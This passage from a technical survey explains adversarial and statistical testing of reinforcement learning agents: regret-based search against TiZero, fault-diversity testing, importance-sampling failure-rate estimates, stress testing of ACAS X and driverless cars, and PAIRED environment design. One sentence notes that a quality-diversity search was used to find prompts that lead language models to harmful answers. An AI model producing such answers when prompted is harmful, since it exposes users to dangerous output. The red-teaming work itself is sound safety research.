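Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. One drew random worlds and kept no archive. Its average estimated regret was slightly below zero, which confirms that TiZero is stronger than the reference policies from random starts. The other filled the same archive as MADRID but drew every new world from scratch instead of altering a stored one. It did about as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind.

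The second baseline is a useful comparison because it also keeps an archive, and differs only in that it doesn't create new worlds by changing archived ones. Early on, many cells are empty or hold weak worlds, so a random draw often improves the archive. Later, a random draw has to beat the best of many earlier ones, and a small change to a world that already gives TiZero trouble is much more likely to produce an improvement.

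In about 90% of the worlds that MADRID generated, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining matches were goalless. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) attributes the goalless matches to randomness in the game. Some may instead come from positions where TiZero concedes and a reference policy does better by holding out for a draw.

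The archive for one late checkpoint contains a world with an estimated regret of 1.75, out of a maximum of 2. Each estimate comes from eight short matches that start from the same position, four with the reference policy on the side in question and four with TiZero. A value of 1.75 means that one match was goalless and that, in the other seven, the side scored every time the reference policy played it and conceded every time TiZero did.

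The 90% covers only the worst world found for each cell and reference policy, and some of those worlds may never occur in a match, so it is not TiZero's failure rate. It does show that TiZero's weaknesses are not confined to one part of the pitch. Worlds with high regret gradually filled the whole archive as the search went on.

Regret tended to be highest when the ball started near the goal that the reference policy was attacking. This may be partly because the objective counts only goals scored within 128 steps. A bad pass in midfield is less likely to lead to a goal in that time, so the search is less likely to keep a world that causes such a pass. To study midfield play, a tester would need longer matches or a reward for something other than goals.

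Later checkpoints also gave higher regret estimates than earlier ones. This fits with the estimates being lower bounds, because a stronger reference policy gets closer to the best possible result and so reveals more of TiZero's shortfall. It also suggests that the true regret is higher than any of the 51 estimates. The bots did about as well as checkpoints from the middle of training. This is encouraging for outside testers, who would rarely have 48 saved copies of somebody else's policy but could use the bots included with the game.

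Samvelyan and colleagues watched replays of the worlds with the highest regret and described 11 kinds of error. Many involve poor finishing. TiZero shoots from narrow angles, shoots while sprinting (which makes it miss more often), or hesitates until a defender takes the ball. It also keeps the ball when a teammate is better placed, or ignores a loose ball that it could reach and score from. Sometimes the player with the ball just runs back and forth.

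TiZero also makes stranger errors. It often passes to teammates who are clearly offside, which gives the opponents a free kick. In some worlds, its players shoot into their own goal under no pressure, while the reference policies counter-attack from the same start and often score. In others, the whole team runs back to defend although the ball is near the opponents' goal, leaving a single attacker without support.

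Samvelyan and colleagues conclude from the offside passes that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules. The problem may be narrower. Random placement probably leaves teammates offside far more often than ordinary play does, so TiZero may have learned to stay onside during an attack without learning what to do when a teammate starts out offside. This weakness might seldom show in ordinary matches, but an opponent who knew about it could try to trigger it.

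The search took less computation than the training. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days on one GPU and ten CPUs, and the researchers repeated the runs with three random seeds. They did not retrain TiZero on what they found, so nobody knows whether each of the 11 kinds of error needs its own fix.

### Many failures or many kinds of failure

A search for the single worst world might have returned one of the own goals. An engineer could have fixed that mistake and still had a team that passes to offside players and runs away from the ball. There may also be no single worst world. With four repetitions, the estimated regret can take only 17 values between −2 and 2. Many worlds therefore tie near the top, and a search for the maximum would return one of them more or less by chance.

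Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that testers should look for varied and informative faults rather than as many as possible. If a thousand worlds lead to the same kind of car crash, one repair to the agent may be enough. Variety also gives a rough measure of coverage (how much of an agent's behaviour a test has exercised), which is otherwise hard to measure for a neural network.

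The researchers compared four ways of testing agents: random testing, MAP-Elites, MDPFuzz (a dedicated tool for testing policies) and Novelty Search, which searches for new behaviour and ignores the reward. The agents' three small tasks were landing a spacecraft, walking on two legs over rough ground, and driving a taxi around a grid to collect and deliver a passenger. The researchers gave each method 5,000 test runs per task and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

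Their cells describe the agent's behaviour, whereas MADRID's describe the world's initial state. For the spacecraft, the two features are where it first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. MAP-Elites kept the run with the lowest total reward in each cell. At least for the walker, low reward is a safer objective than in a maze, because the obstacles are far enough apart for a perfect walker to pass them all.

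The table shows how many more or fewer faults each method found than random testing did.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three tasks. Novelty Search did better on the walker, but its results varied a lot between seeds. Looking for variety did not reduce the number of faults MAP-Elites found, which is a little surprising, since it uses part of its testing budget on cells where the agent does well. Those cells may have served as stepping stones, as they did in the football archive.

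The evidence that MAP-Elites found more *kinds* of fault is weaker. On the spacecraft task, its faults covered up to 189% more cells than those from random testing, so variety grew almost as fast as the number of faults. On the other two tasks, the number of cells did not differ significantly, and the extra faults were mostly repeats.

Even the spacecraft result depends on how one measures variety. Mazouni and colleagues also compared the final states of the failed runs and found them up to 30% closer together for the quality-diversity methods than for random testing. They interpret this to mean that the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the terrain. An engineer might well consider these failures a single fault, although they count as many by the first measure.

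The choice of features also affects how many faults a search finds. On the walker task, Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of features, such as the distance covered and the angle of the body. MAP-Elites beat random testing with every pair, by 11.5% to 30%. Novelty Search ranged from about 20% worse than random testing to 90% better. MAP-Elites is therefore the safer choice for a tester who is unsure which features matter.

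In these experiments, the researchers fixed all the randomness in the simulator, so each world always produced the same run. Some of the faults might disappear with a different random seed. In a game with random outcomes, the same world can also produce different behaviour on different runs, so it may not belong to a single cell. MADRID avoids this second problem because the ball's starting position is part of the world and doesn't vary between runs.

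But the ball's position is only loosely related to the kind of mistake TiZero makes. The archive had 8,160 cells, but neighbouring cells mostly had similar regret, and many of them probably contain the same error. People identified the 11 kinds of error by watching replays. The archive helped modestly by ensuring that the replays came from all over the pitch, but it could not sort them by cause.

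A cell with low regret also needs careful interpretation. It may mean that TiZero plays well from there, that the search was not thorough enough, or that none of the reference policies plays any better. Kohli and colleagues warn that testing against a weak adversary gives a false sense of security, and the same applies to every low-regret cell in an archive.

Researchers have since used such archives beyond football. Samvelyan's thesis uses the same kind of search to find prompts that lead language models to produce harmful answers, and Meta used that method to test and improve its Llama 3 models. For robots, *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* defines the cells by the control model's internal representation of a scene, so nobody has to choose features such as the position of a ball. Such a cell has no plain description, however, so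 an engineer has to look at its scenes to find out what they have in common.

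## Estimating how often an agent fails from deliberately hard cases

The football archive cannot show how often TiZero plays badly in ordinary matches. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs a failure rate as well as examples. A search for hard worlds can provide that rate if the tester knows how much more often the search visits each world than random testing would.

### What a clean record proves

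Random testing estimates the failure rate as the share of runs that fail. It is much less informative when no run fails. If the true failure rate is F, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − F)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when nF is about 3. After n runs without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 runs, this bound is about 0.3%.

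*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, applies this kind of reasoning to a driverless car. If the car's maker decides that one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, the car must cause fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, it would have to drive 300 million miles without causing an accident to show this with 95% confidence. A car exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without causing an accident.

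Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. With k failures, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so getting it down to 10% of the estimate requires about 100 failures. One of the agents in the DeepMind experiments fails once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting 100 failures would take 11 million episodes, about 40 times as many as the agent was trained on.

### Weighting failures by how rare their worlds are

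Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, reduces this cost. Let p(x) be the probability that the ordinary generator produces world x, and f(x) the agent's failure rate in that world. The overall failure rate is F = Σ p(x)f(x), summed over all worlds. The tester draws worlds from a different distribution q, which favours hard ones, and corrects for this when counting failures:

estimate of F = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

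where cᵢ is 1 if the agent failed in the i-th run and 0 if it succeeded. If q makes a certain maze 50 times as common as usual, each failure there counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals F. World x is drawn with probability q(x), leads to a failure with probability f(x) and then adds p(x)/q(x), so q(x) cancels and the world's average contribution per draw is p(x)f(x). This only requires that q give some chance to every world that the generator can produce and in which the agent might fail.

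Suppose that 1% of worlds are hard, with a failure rate of 10%, and the other 99% are easy, with a failure rate of 0.01%. The overall rate is

F = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0011, or about 0.11%.

The table compares four ways of dividing the runs between the two kinds of world. The last column shows how many runs are needed to reduce the standard error to 10% of F.

| Sampling | Share of runs in hard worlds | Variance of one run | Runs needed |
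|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 0.00110 | 91,000 |
| Half and half | 50% | 0.00021 | 18,000 |
| Optimal | 24% | 0.00017 | 14,000 |
| Nearly all hard | 99% | 0.0098 | 812,000 |

With half-and-half sampling, a failure in a hard world counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a failure in an easy world as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The test needs a fifth as many runs as random sampling. Most of the remaining variance comes from the easy worlds, where failures are rare but have a large weight, so moving some runs to the easy worlds reduces the variance further.

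The last row shows what happens when a tester concentrates too heavily on hard worlds. A failure in an easy world then counts as 99 failures. In a test of 1,000 runs, only about ten are in easy worlds, and the chance that any of those ten fails is about one in 1,000. Nearly every test will therefore give an estimate of about 0.10%, which is slightly too low, while about one in 1,000 will give an estimate of around 10%. The average over many tests is still right, but that doesn't help a tester who runs only one.

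The best distribution follows from the formula for the variance of one weighted outcome:

variance = Σ p(x)²f(x)/q(x) − F²

Only the first term depends on q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its minimum is (Σ p(x)√f(x))², which it reaches when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). Uesato and colleagues prove this for agents whose runs have random outcomes. In the example, a hard world is 1,000 times as likely as an easy one to cause a failure, but the best q raises the frequency of hard worlds relative to easy ones by a factor of only √1000, or about 32.

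The square root arises because the same world can lead to success on one run and failure on the next. When f is small, the standard deviation of a single outcome is about √f, so the rule assigns runs in proportion to the uncertainty that each world contributes. If each world led to the same outcome on every run, f would be either 0 or 1 for that world, and the best distribution would contain only worlds where the agent fails. The estimate would then have zero variance, but the tester would need to know every failure in advance to construct that distribution.

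### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

In practice nobody knows f(x), and learning it from a good agent is difficult because the agent fails so rarely. The humanoid agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes had trained for about 275,000 episodes. Running its final version for another 275,000 would produce two or three failures, far too few to train a neural network.

Uesato and colleagues instead used the agent's failures during training. Their predictor is a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from the stage of training, the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions and a description of the world. They left out data from the earliest part of training, when the agent failed very often. Collecting the remaining data required no runs beyond training itself.

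The predictor only needs to get the relative failure rates of different worlds right. Suppose the failure rate has the form g(x)h(θ), where x is the world and θ is the version of the agent. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. An error in h multiplies every prediction by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the worlds and the best q unchanged.

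The estimator then works as follows:

1. Draw a world x from the ordinary generator and compute the predicted failure rate f̂(x).
2. Run the agent there with probability √f̂(x). Otherwise discard the world and draw another.
3. If the agent fails, add 1/√f̂(x) to a running total.
4. After n runs, divide the total by n, then multiply by the average of √f̂ over a large separate batch of random worlds.

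Discarding worlds adds little computing time, because a prediction takes far less than a simulated episode. A bad predictor makes the estimate less precise but leaves it unbiased, as long as its predictions never reach zero. To find a single failure as fast as possible, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only in the one where the same predictor gave the highest failure rate, and repeated this until the agent failed.

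### Results on driving and a simulated humanoid

The driving agent controls a car on generated tracks, each described by 12 numbers, and fails if it hits a wall. The humanoid agent controls 21 joint movements and must stay standing from a given starting pose. It fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. The poses came from runs in which another trained agent did not fall, so a capable agent can stay standing from each one. Choosing poses this way serves the same purpose as the reference policies in the football study, but happens before the search begins.

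For each task, the table gives median results across five agents for finding a failure, and the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | Finding one failure: random | Finding one failure: predictor | Estimating the rate: random | Estimating the rate: predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

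The predictor found failures with 198 times fewer episodes in driving and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid. The gains in computing time were smaller. A random search took 77 hours on average to find a humanoid failure, while the guided search took six minutes after 70 minutes spent training the predictor.

The method improved estimates of the failure rate less than it improved the search for failures, by 14 times for driving and 34 times for the humanoid. This is because an estimate has to cover every kind of world in which the agent fails, while a search can keep returning to the kind that looks worst. The estimates agreed with very long random tests, of 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, which is good evidence that the predictor had not overlooked a large group of failures. Such a check is possible only where simulation takes so little compute that the method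 isn't needed.

The researchers also compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at intervals during training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing could not distinguish between those 36. If the episodes were divided equally, each version had about 10,000, and completing that many without a failure only shows a failure rate below about 0.03%. Using the predictor, the researchers chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one that random testing would pick on average. Taking the last version would have been a poor alternative, because reliability did not rise steadily during training, when failures had become too rare for the agent to learn much from them.

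The driving agents had trained on a harder mix of tracks than the test used, with sharper turns, and this cut their failure rate about 20-fold. The result supports the World Agent's finding that practice on sharp corners reduces crashes on ordinary tracks, although here the researchers designed the harder tracks by hand.

### If strong agents fail in new ways

The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related worlds. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that the approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions.

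The worked example shows how such an error could go unnoticed. Suppose one world in 1,000 belongs to a third kind, in which the final agent always fails but earlier versions almost never did. These worlds add 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, nearly doubling it. If the predictor gives them a failure rate of one in a million, the estimator will visit them about once on average in 14,000 runs, and there is roughly one chance in three that it never visits them. In that case its estimate will be about 0.11%, when the true rate is 0.21%. The standard error calculated from the runs will look normal, because nothing in the data reflects the missing worlds. A random test of the same length would include about 14 of them.

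Some features of the method reduce this risk. A predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate the failure rate, which keeps q from becoming very small. For the humanoid, the researchers used a predictor that compares a pose with the 32 most similar poses in its training data and predicts a higher failure rate when none is close. They also suggest running a random test alongside and using its result if it finds several failures. At worst, this doubles the number of runs.

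The simplest way to use training failures is to rerun the finished agent in the worlds where it failed during training, most recent first. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. But one of the five agents had learned to handle every pose it had failed in during training, while still failing in others. For driving, the test's generator could produce fewer than 20 of the failed training tracks, and the final agent passed all of those.

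*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) examined learned predictors and replay more closely. Its tool, Indago, also trains a predictor on an agent's training record, but then searches for worlds with a high predicted failure rate instead of choosing among random ones. The version that performed best overall starts from a world where the agent failed in training and repeatedly changes the number that most influences the prediction. The tests used agents that park a car, walk as a humanoid and drive on generated roads, and every method proposed 100 worlds for each agent.

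| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predictor with random candidates | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Hill climbing alters one world at a time, while the genetic algorithm combines and alters a whole population. Over the three tasks, hill climbing found on average 50% more failures than choosing among random candidates, and the failures were more varied. The genetic algorithm found still more failures, but they were less varied.

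Replay did best in parking but was no better than random testing for the humanoid. It also found different failures from Indago's, so Biagiola and Tonella recommend using both. In a second experiment, they trained the agents on easier worlds, and replay was no better than random testing in either parking or the humanoid task. A predictor of how close the agent came to failing, measured for example by how far the car strayed from the middle of the road, worked better in this experiment than a predictor of failure itself. It could learn from near misses as well as from the few failures.

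After further training in the failure worlds, the agents learned to complete all of them, which proves that the worlds were solvable. This test doesn't need a separate reference policy, but the tester has to retrain the agent.

The predictors were weak. On a set of held-out training episodes, the driving predictor was right 25% of the time when it predicted a failure, and it predicted only 12% of the failures that occurred. This can be enough for a search, which needs only a rough direction, but an estimator is more sensitive because every failure to which the predictor assigns a low probability either gets a large weight or is never sampled. Indago also gives no probability q(x) for the worlds it proposes, so the weighted formula cannot use its failures.

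Learned predictors still help in newer driving systems, though the gains are smaller. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports a failure rate 129% higher than with random testing, averaged over two driving systems, and 38% higher than with an earlier predictor.

### The likeliest path to a collision

Uesato's team and Indago choose each world before the run starts. In aviation and road traffic, danger often builds during the run, as pilots or drivers make one move after another. In these settings, a world has to include everything that happens around the agent during the run, such as each turn or descent of the other aircraft.

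Failure is also too easy to arrange in these settings. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment and leave it no way to avoid a collision. Their method therefore looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure:

maximise p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … , subject to the run ending in failure

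where xₜ is the disturbance at step t, such as a pilot's change of course, sₜ is the state of the simulation at that moment, and p comes from a model of normal behaviour.

A reinforcement learning algorithm acts as an adversary that chooses the disturbances. Its reward at each step is log p(xₜ | sₜ), and these rewards sum to the logarithm of the product of these probabilities. It also receives a bonus if the run ends in failure, and otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance between the two aircraft, which lets it learn from near misses. The adversary is therefore trained to cause a collision with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

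The researchers tested a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program, so they could not inspect its internal state. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random seeds. A tree search tries different sequences of seeds, extends the promising ones and completes each run with randomly chosen seeds. Engineers can replay an encounter because the same sequence always reproduces it.

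The airspace model came from a large body of US radar data. The search ran 2,000 simulations for each of 100 encounters between two aircraft that started in positions likely to lead to trouble. In 18 encounters it found a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then obeyed an instruction to climb.

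The search found a near collision in 18% of the encounters. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one. The 18% is far above the failure rate of ACAS X. In random simulations of about six million encounters, a version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 0.017%, about 20% lower than that of the system it was to replace.

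The most likely path to failure may also account for little of the total risk. If one path has a probability of one in a million and 1,000 others each have a probability of one in ten million, the others are together 100 times as likely as the first, but the search is designed to return only the first. Ranking paths by probability also depends heavily on the model. In one near collision, one aircraft turned unusually fast and the other descended rapidly. The researchers considered this combination very rare in practice, but the airspace model gave it a probability density about 12 times that of the crossing described above.

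Lee and colleagues also describe a version that compares two systems. It runs ACAS X and its predecessor, which serves as a reference policy, in parallel simulations with the same seeds, and rewards the adversary if ACAS X fails and its predecessor does not.

The method has since spread to other forms of transport. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes its use for ships. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. In the truck scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead on a highway, and the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed. After 1,000 episodes of training, the adversary caused a crash in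 94.6% of 300 runs.

Almost all of those crashes followed one pattern, and the errors behind them were extremely improbable. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far, caused a crash in only 3.1% of runs, but with more varied and far likelier errors. The adversary probably produces such improbable errors because of its reward. Reducing the penalty for a run without a crash from 10,000 to 1,000 made the errors much more probable and lowered the share of runs that ended in a crash from 96% to 72%. With a large penalty, even an improbable crash earns a higher reward than no crash, so the adversary has little incentive to search for a likelier one.

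Braking could not have prevented four of the nine crashes that the second method caused, and the researchers blame the planner for the other five. The 2,000 runs without a crash are a better guide to the truck's failure rate. By the 3/n rule, the rate is below 0.15% for this manoeuvre under the assumed sensor errors. The researchers chose those errors as an upper limit on what an acceptable sensor might produce, so the truck's real sensors should be more accurate.

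### Traffic trained to test driverless cars

Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures but doesn't estimate the failure rate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) combines a trained adversary with importance sampling to do both.

The method starts with a model of normal traffic, built from large records of real driving in Michigan. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each surrounding vehicle a probability for each of 33 actions: 31 levels of acceleration or braking and a lane change to either side. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its starting positions and all the actions that follow. A second version of the traffic behaves the same way except at critical moments, when a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous move.

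Suppose a driver would normally cut in at such a moment with probability 0.001, and the network raises this to 0.1. If the driver cuts in, the run gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, so a crash counts as a hundredth of a crash. If the driver doesn't cut in, the weight is 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. These weights multiply over a run, which is why the researchers change so few actions. After 100 such moments without a cut-in, the weight would be about 34,000, and a single crash in that run could outweigh all the other results in the test.

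The network's reward comes from the variance formula, so it learns to make the estimate precise. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because crashes were too rare, and nearly all of the data came from moments when nothing the other vehicles did could matter. Feng and colleagues trained only on the remaining, critical moments, which meant discarding 99.8% of the steps on a two-lane highway.

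Rewarding low variance can make a network underestimate the crash rate. If the network learns only from its own runs, those runs never include crashes caused by moves it doesn't try, and its estimates look precise because those crashes are missing. This happened when the researchers trained a network this way. They solved the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that makes the dangerous move with a probability of 1% at critical moments and otherwise follows normal traffic.

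The next table shows how many tests each kind of traffic needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. For normal traffic, this means waiting for about 30 crashes.

| Test | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
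| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

On the short highway, the simulated car crashed in 0.32% of runs with trained traffic, against 0.000016% with normal traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed, both overall and for separate types of crash. The researchers confirmed this with 234 million tests in normal traffic, one of the strongest checks of the method. The speed-ups exclude the computation used to train the traffic, but a tester can reuse the same traffic for more than one car. When a second driving model was tested without retraining the traffic, the method estimated its crash rate accurately and about 1,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

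The last two rows come from tests of a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving program. The car drove on empty test tracks while a computer sent it the positions of virtual vehicles. The speed-ups in these rows are much larger, but they are not comparable with the others because the researchers used a simpler model of normal traffic. The full model would have required around 10,000 laps. The tests show that the method works with a physical car, but the measured crash rates apply only to the simplified traffic.

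### The dependence on normal traffic

Every rate in this section depends on p, the distribution of ordinary worlds. An "unbiased" estimate matches, on average, the rate found by long random testing in the same simulator. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, and most crashes follow a cut-in, the estimated crash rate will be about half the true rate, however many tests the researchers run. Inaccuracies in the simulator's physics or sensors would add further error. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, but left other factors, such as weather, to later work.

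*TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator for this kind of testing, also argues that a crash rate measured on a prepared list of dangerous situations is unreliable, because the list does not reflect how often they arise. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses that simulator and checks that its normal traffic produces realistic crash rates and crash types. This is a useful test of p itself, although a model can match human drivers' overall crash rate and still be wrong about the situations that are hard for a particular driverless car.

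A longer study applied the method to Autoware in a simulated version of the urban test track. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) pairs a test on fixed scenarios with an estimate of the crash rate in continuous traffic. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), estimating the crash rate took about 3,500 episodes and 936 hours on several cloud servers. It also revealed problems that nobody had written a scenario for, including one in which the car stopped at an intersection and blocked the traffic behind it.

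Some optimised traffic comes without weights. In *ScenePilot* (2026), an optimised vehicle causes a collision in 89% of runs at an unprotected left turn, and in 91% with more vehicles on the road. Such a vehicle is useful for finding crashes, but the 89% depends on how strongly the vehicle is optimised to cause them, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in normal traffic.

Companies already use related methods. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests driving systems, mentioned subset simulation, which splits a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. If one run in ten comes within two metres of another car, one in ten of those comes within half a metre, and one in ten of those crashes, the crash rate is 0.1%. Each step can be estimated from far fewer runs than the crash rate itself would need. The method requires a graded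 measure such as distance, so Uesato and colleagues, who recorded only whether the agent failed, did not use it. The practitioners mainly complained that such methods work poorly when a scenario has many variables.

The 3/n rule applies only to random tests, not to weighted estimates. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a weighted estimator with a guaranteed error bound for a finite number of samples. The bound covers error from random sampling, but a tester still has to establish separately that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

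## Training worlds chosen by regret

The World Agent chose one batch of worlds and trained new agents on it. The search can also run throughout training, so the worlds change as the agent improves.

### Designers that lower the agent's return

In *Learning to Design Games*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017) treated maze design as a contest between an agent and a designer. The agent tries to walk from one corner of a grid to the opposite corner in as few steps as it can, while the designer arranges walls to make the walk longer. The designer adjusts its mazes to the current agent, the agent trains in the new mazes until it has adapted, and the cycle repeats.

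In one version the walls are soft, meaning that each cell has some probability of blocking an agent that tries to enter. A small change in these probabilities causes a small change in the agent's expected return, so this designer has a gradient to follow. The researchers derived it by swapping the roles of agent and environment. From the designer's side, the agent's position s and its move a make up the situation, and the next position s′ is the designer's choice. The standard formula for improving a policy then gives

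∇J = E[∇ log P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

where J is the agent's expected return, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the move leads to s′, and V(s′) is the return the agent can expect from there. The designer steps against this gradient, which makes moves to valuable positions less likely. In a 5 × 5 maze, the blocking probabilities had to add up to 1, with at most 0.5 in any cell. The best use of them is to put 0.5 on both cells next to the start, or on both next to the end, because every route passes through one of the two. The method found one of these solutions against a perfect agent and against a deep Q-network.

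Solid walls provide no such gradient, so a neural network placed them one at a time and learned by reinforcement to minimise the agent's return. It built different mazes for different agents. For a perfect agent, it built long, narrow corridors without forks. For a poorly trained deep Q-network, it built mazes with many forks. For an agent that explores each branch to its end before trying another, it built wide areas with a single entrance, where the agent had to visit every cell twice.

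The perfect agent already takes the shortest route through the long corridor, so its regret there is zero and no training could improve it.

A designer of this kind would score highest by sealing off the goal. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by disallowing any wall that completely blocked the agent. That check is easy in a small grid but much harder for a robot on rough ground. POET, a 2019 method that evolves terrain for a two-legged walker, uses a hand-set filter instead. It keeps only terrains where the walker's return is between 50 and 300, according to *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022).

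Dennis and colleagues tried a return-minimising adversary with no such filter. It applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and its maximum strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. Once the adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

### Worlds with free parameters

Dennis and colleagues replaced return with regret, which is zero in an unsolvable world. They start from the standard mathematical description of a single world, the partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, a reward function, a discount factor, and two rules: one for how actions change the state and one for what the agent observes. Their *underspecified* process adds a set Θ of free parameters, such as the positions of the walls. The rule for changes of state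 becomes

P(s′ | s, a, θ)

so choosing θ from Θ settles which world the agent is in. The parameters can also vary from step to step, like the forces on the hopping robot.

The developer decides what may vary, and the algorithm for unsupervised environment design determines how often each setting comes up by mapping the agent's current policy to a probability distribution over Θ. Different mappings correspond to different rules in decision theory for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. Domain randomisation treats all worlds as equally likely. Choosing worlds that minimise the agent's return corresponds to maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Choosing worlds by regret corresponds to minimax regret, the rule of choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

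The rules can lead to very different choices. Suppose there are five worlds, and a return of 75 or more counts as a success. Policy A gets 75 in every world. Each of five other policies gets 0 in a different world and 100 in the other four.

| Policy | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Any of the other five | 80 | 0 | 100 |

Averaging favours a policy that fails in one world out of five, while minimax regret chooses A. Maximin also chooses A here, but it chooses a useless policy in another of Dennis and colleagues' examples. In that example, one policy scores 0 in both of two worlds, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin chooses the policy that scores 0 in both because its worst score is one point higher.

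Dennis and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. They assume that the gap between the lowest return for success and the highest return for failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, whereas a policy that fails in a solvable world has a regret of at least the gap there. A policy that minimises its largest regret must therefore also succeed wherever success is possible.

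The reward in their own mazes does not meet this condition. An agent that reaches the goal at step M, out of at most T, receives 1 − 0.9M/T. Rewards for success therefore range from 0.1 to nearly 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the gap between the worst success and a failure is only 0.1. A policy that reaches the goal slowly in an easy maze can have more regret than one that never reaches the goal in a hard maze. Making the reward for arriving larger than the bonus for speed would restore the guarantee.

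### The three players of PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues' method estimates regret with a second agent. Its full name is Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED, and it trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to use. The antagonist is a reference policy that keeps learning. The third network, the designer, builds the worlds. Each round has four steps:

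1. The designer places the start, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a 13 × 13 grid, one object at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each run several episodes in the finished maze.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the designer and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

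Using the antagonist's best return makes sense in a maze where the same moves always have the same result, because an agent can get that return again by repeating the moves. In a world where results depend partly on luck, the best return from several episodes could exceed what any policy gets on average.

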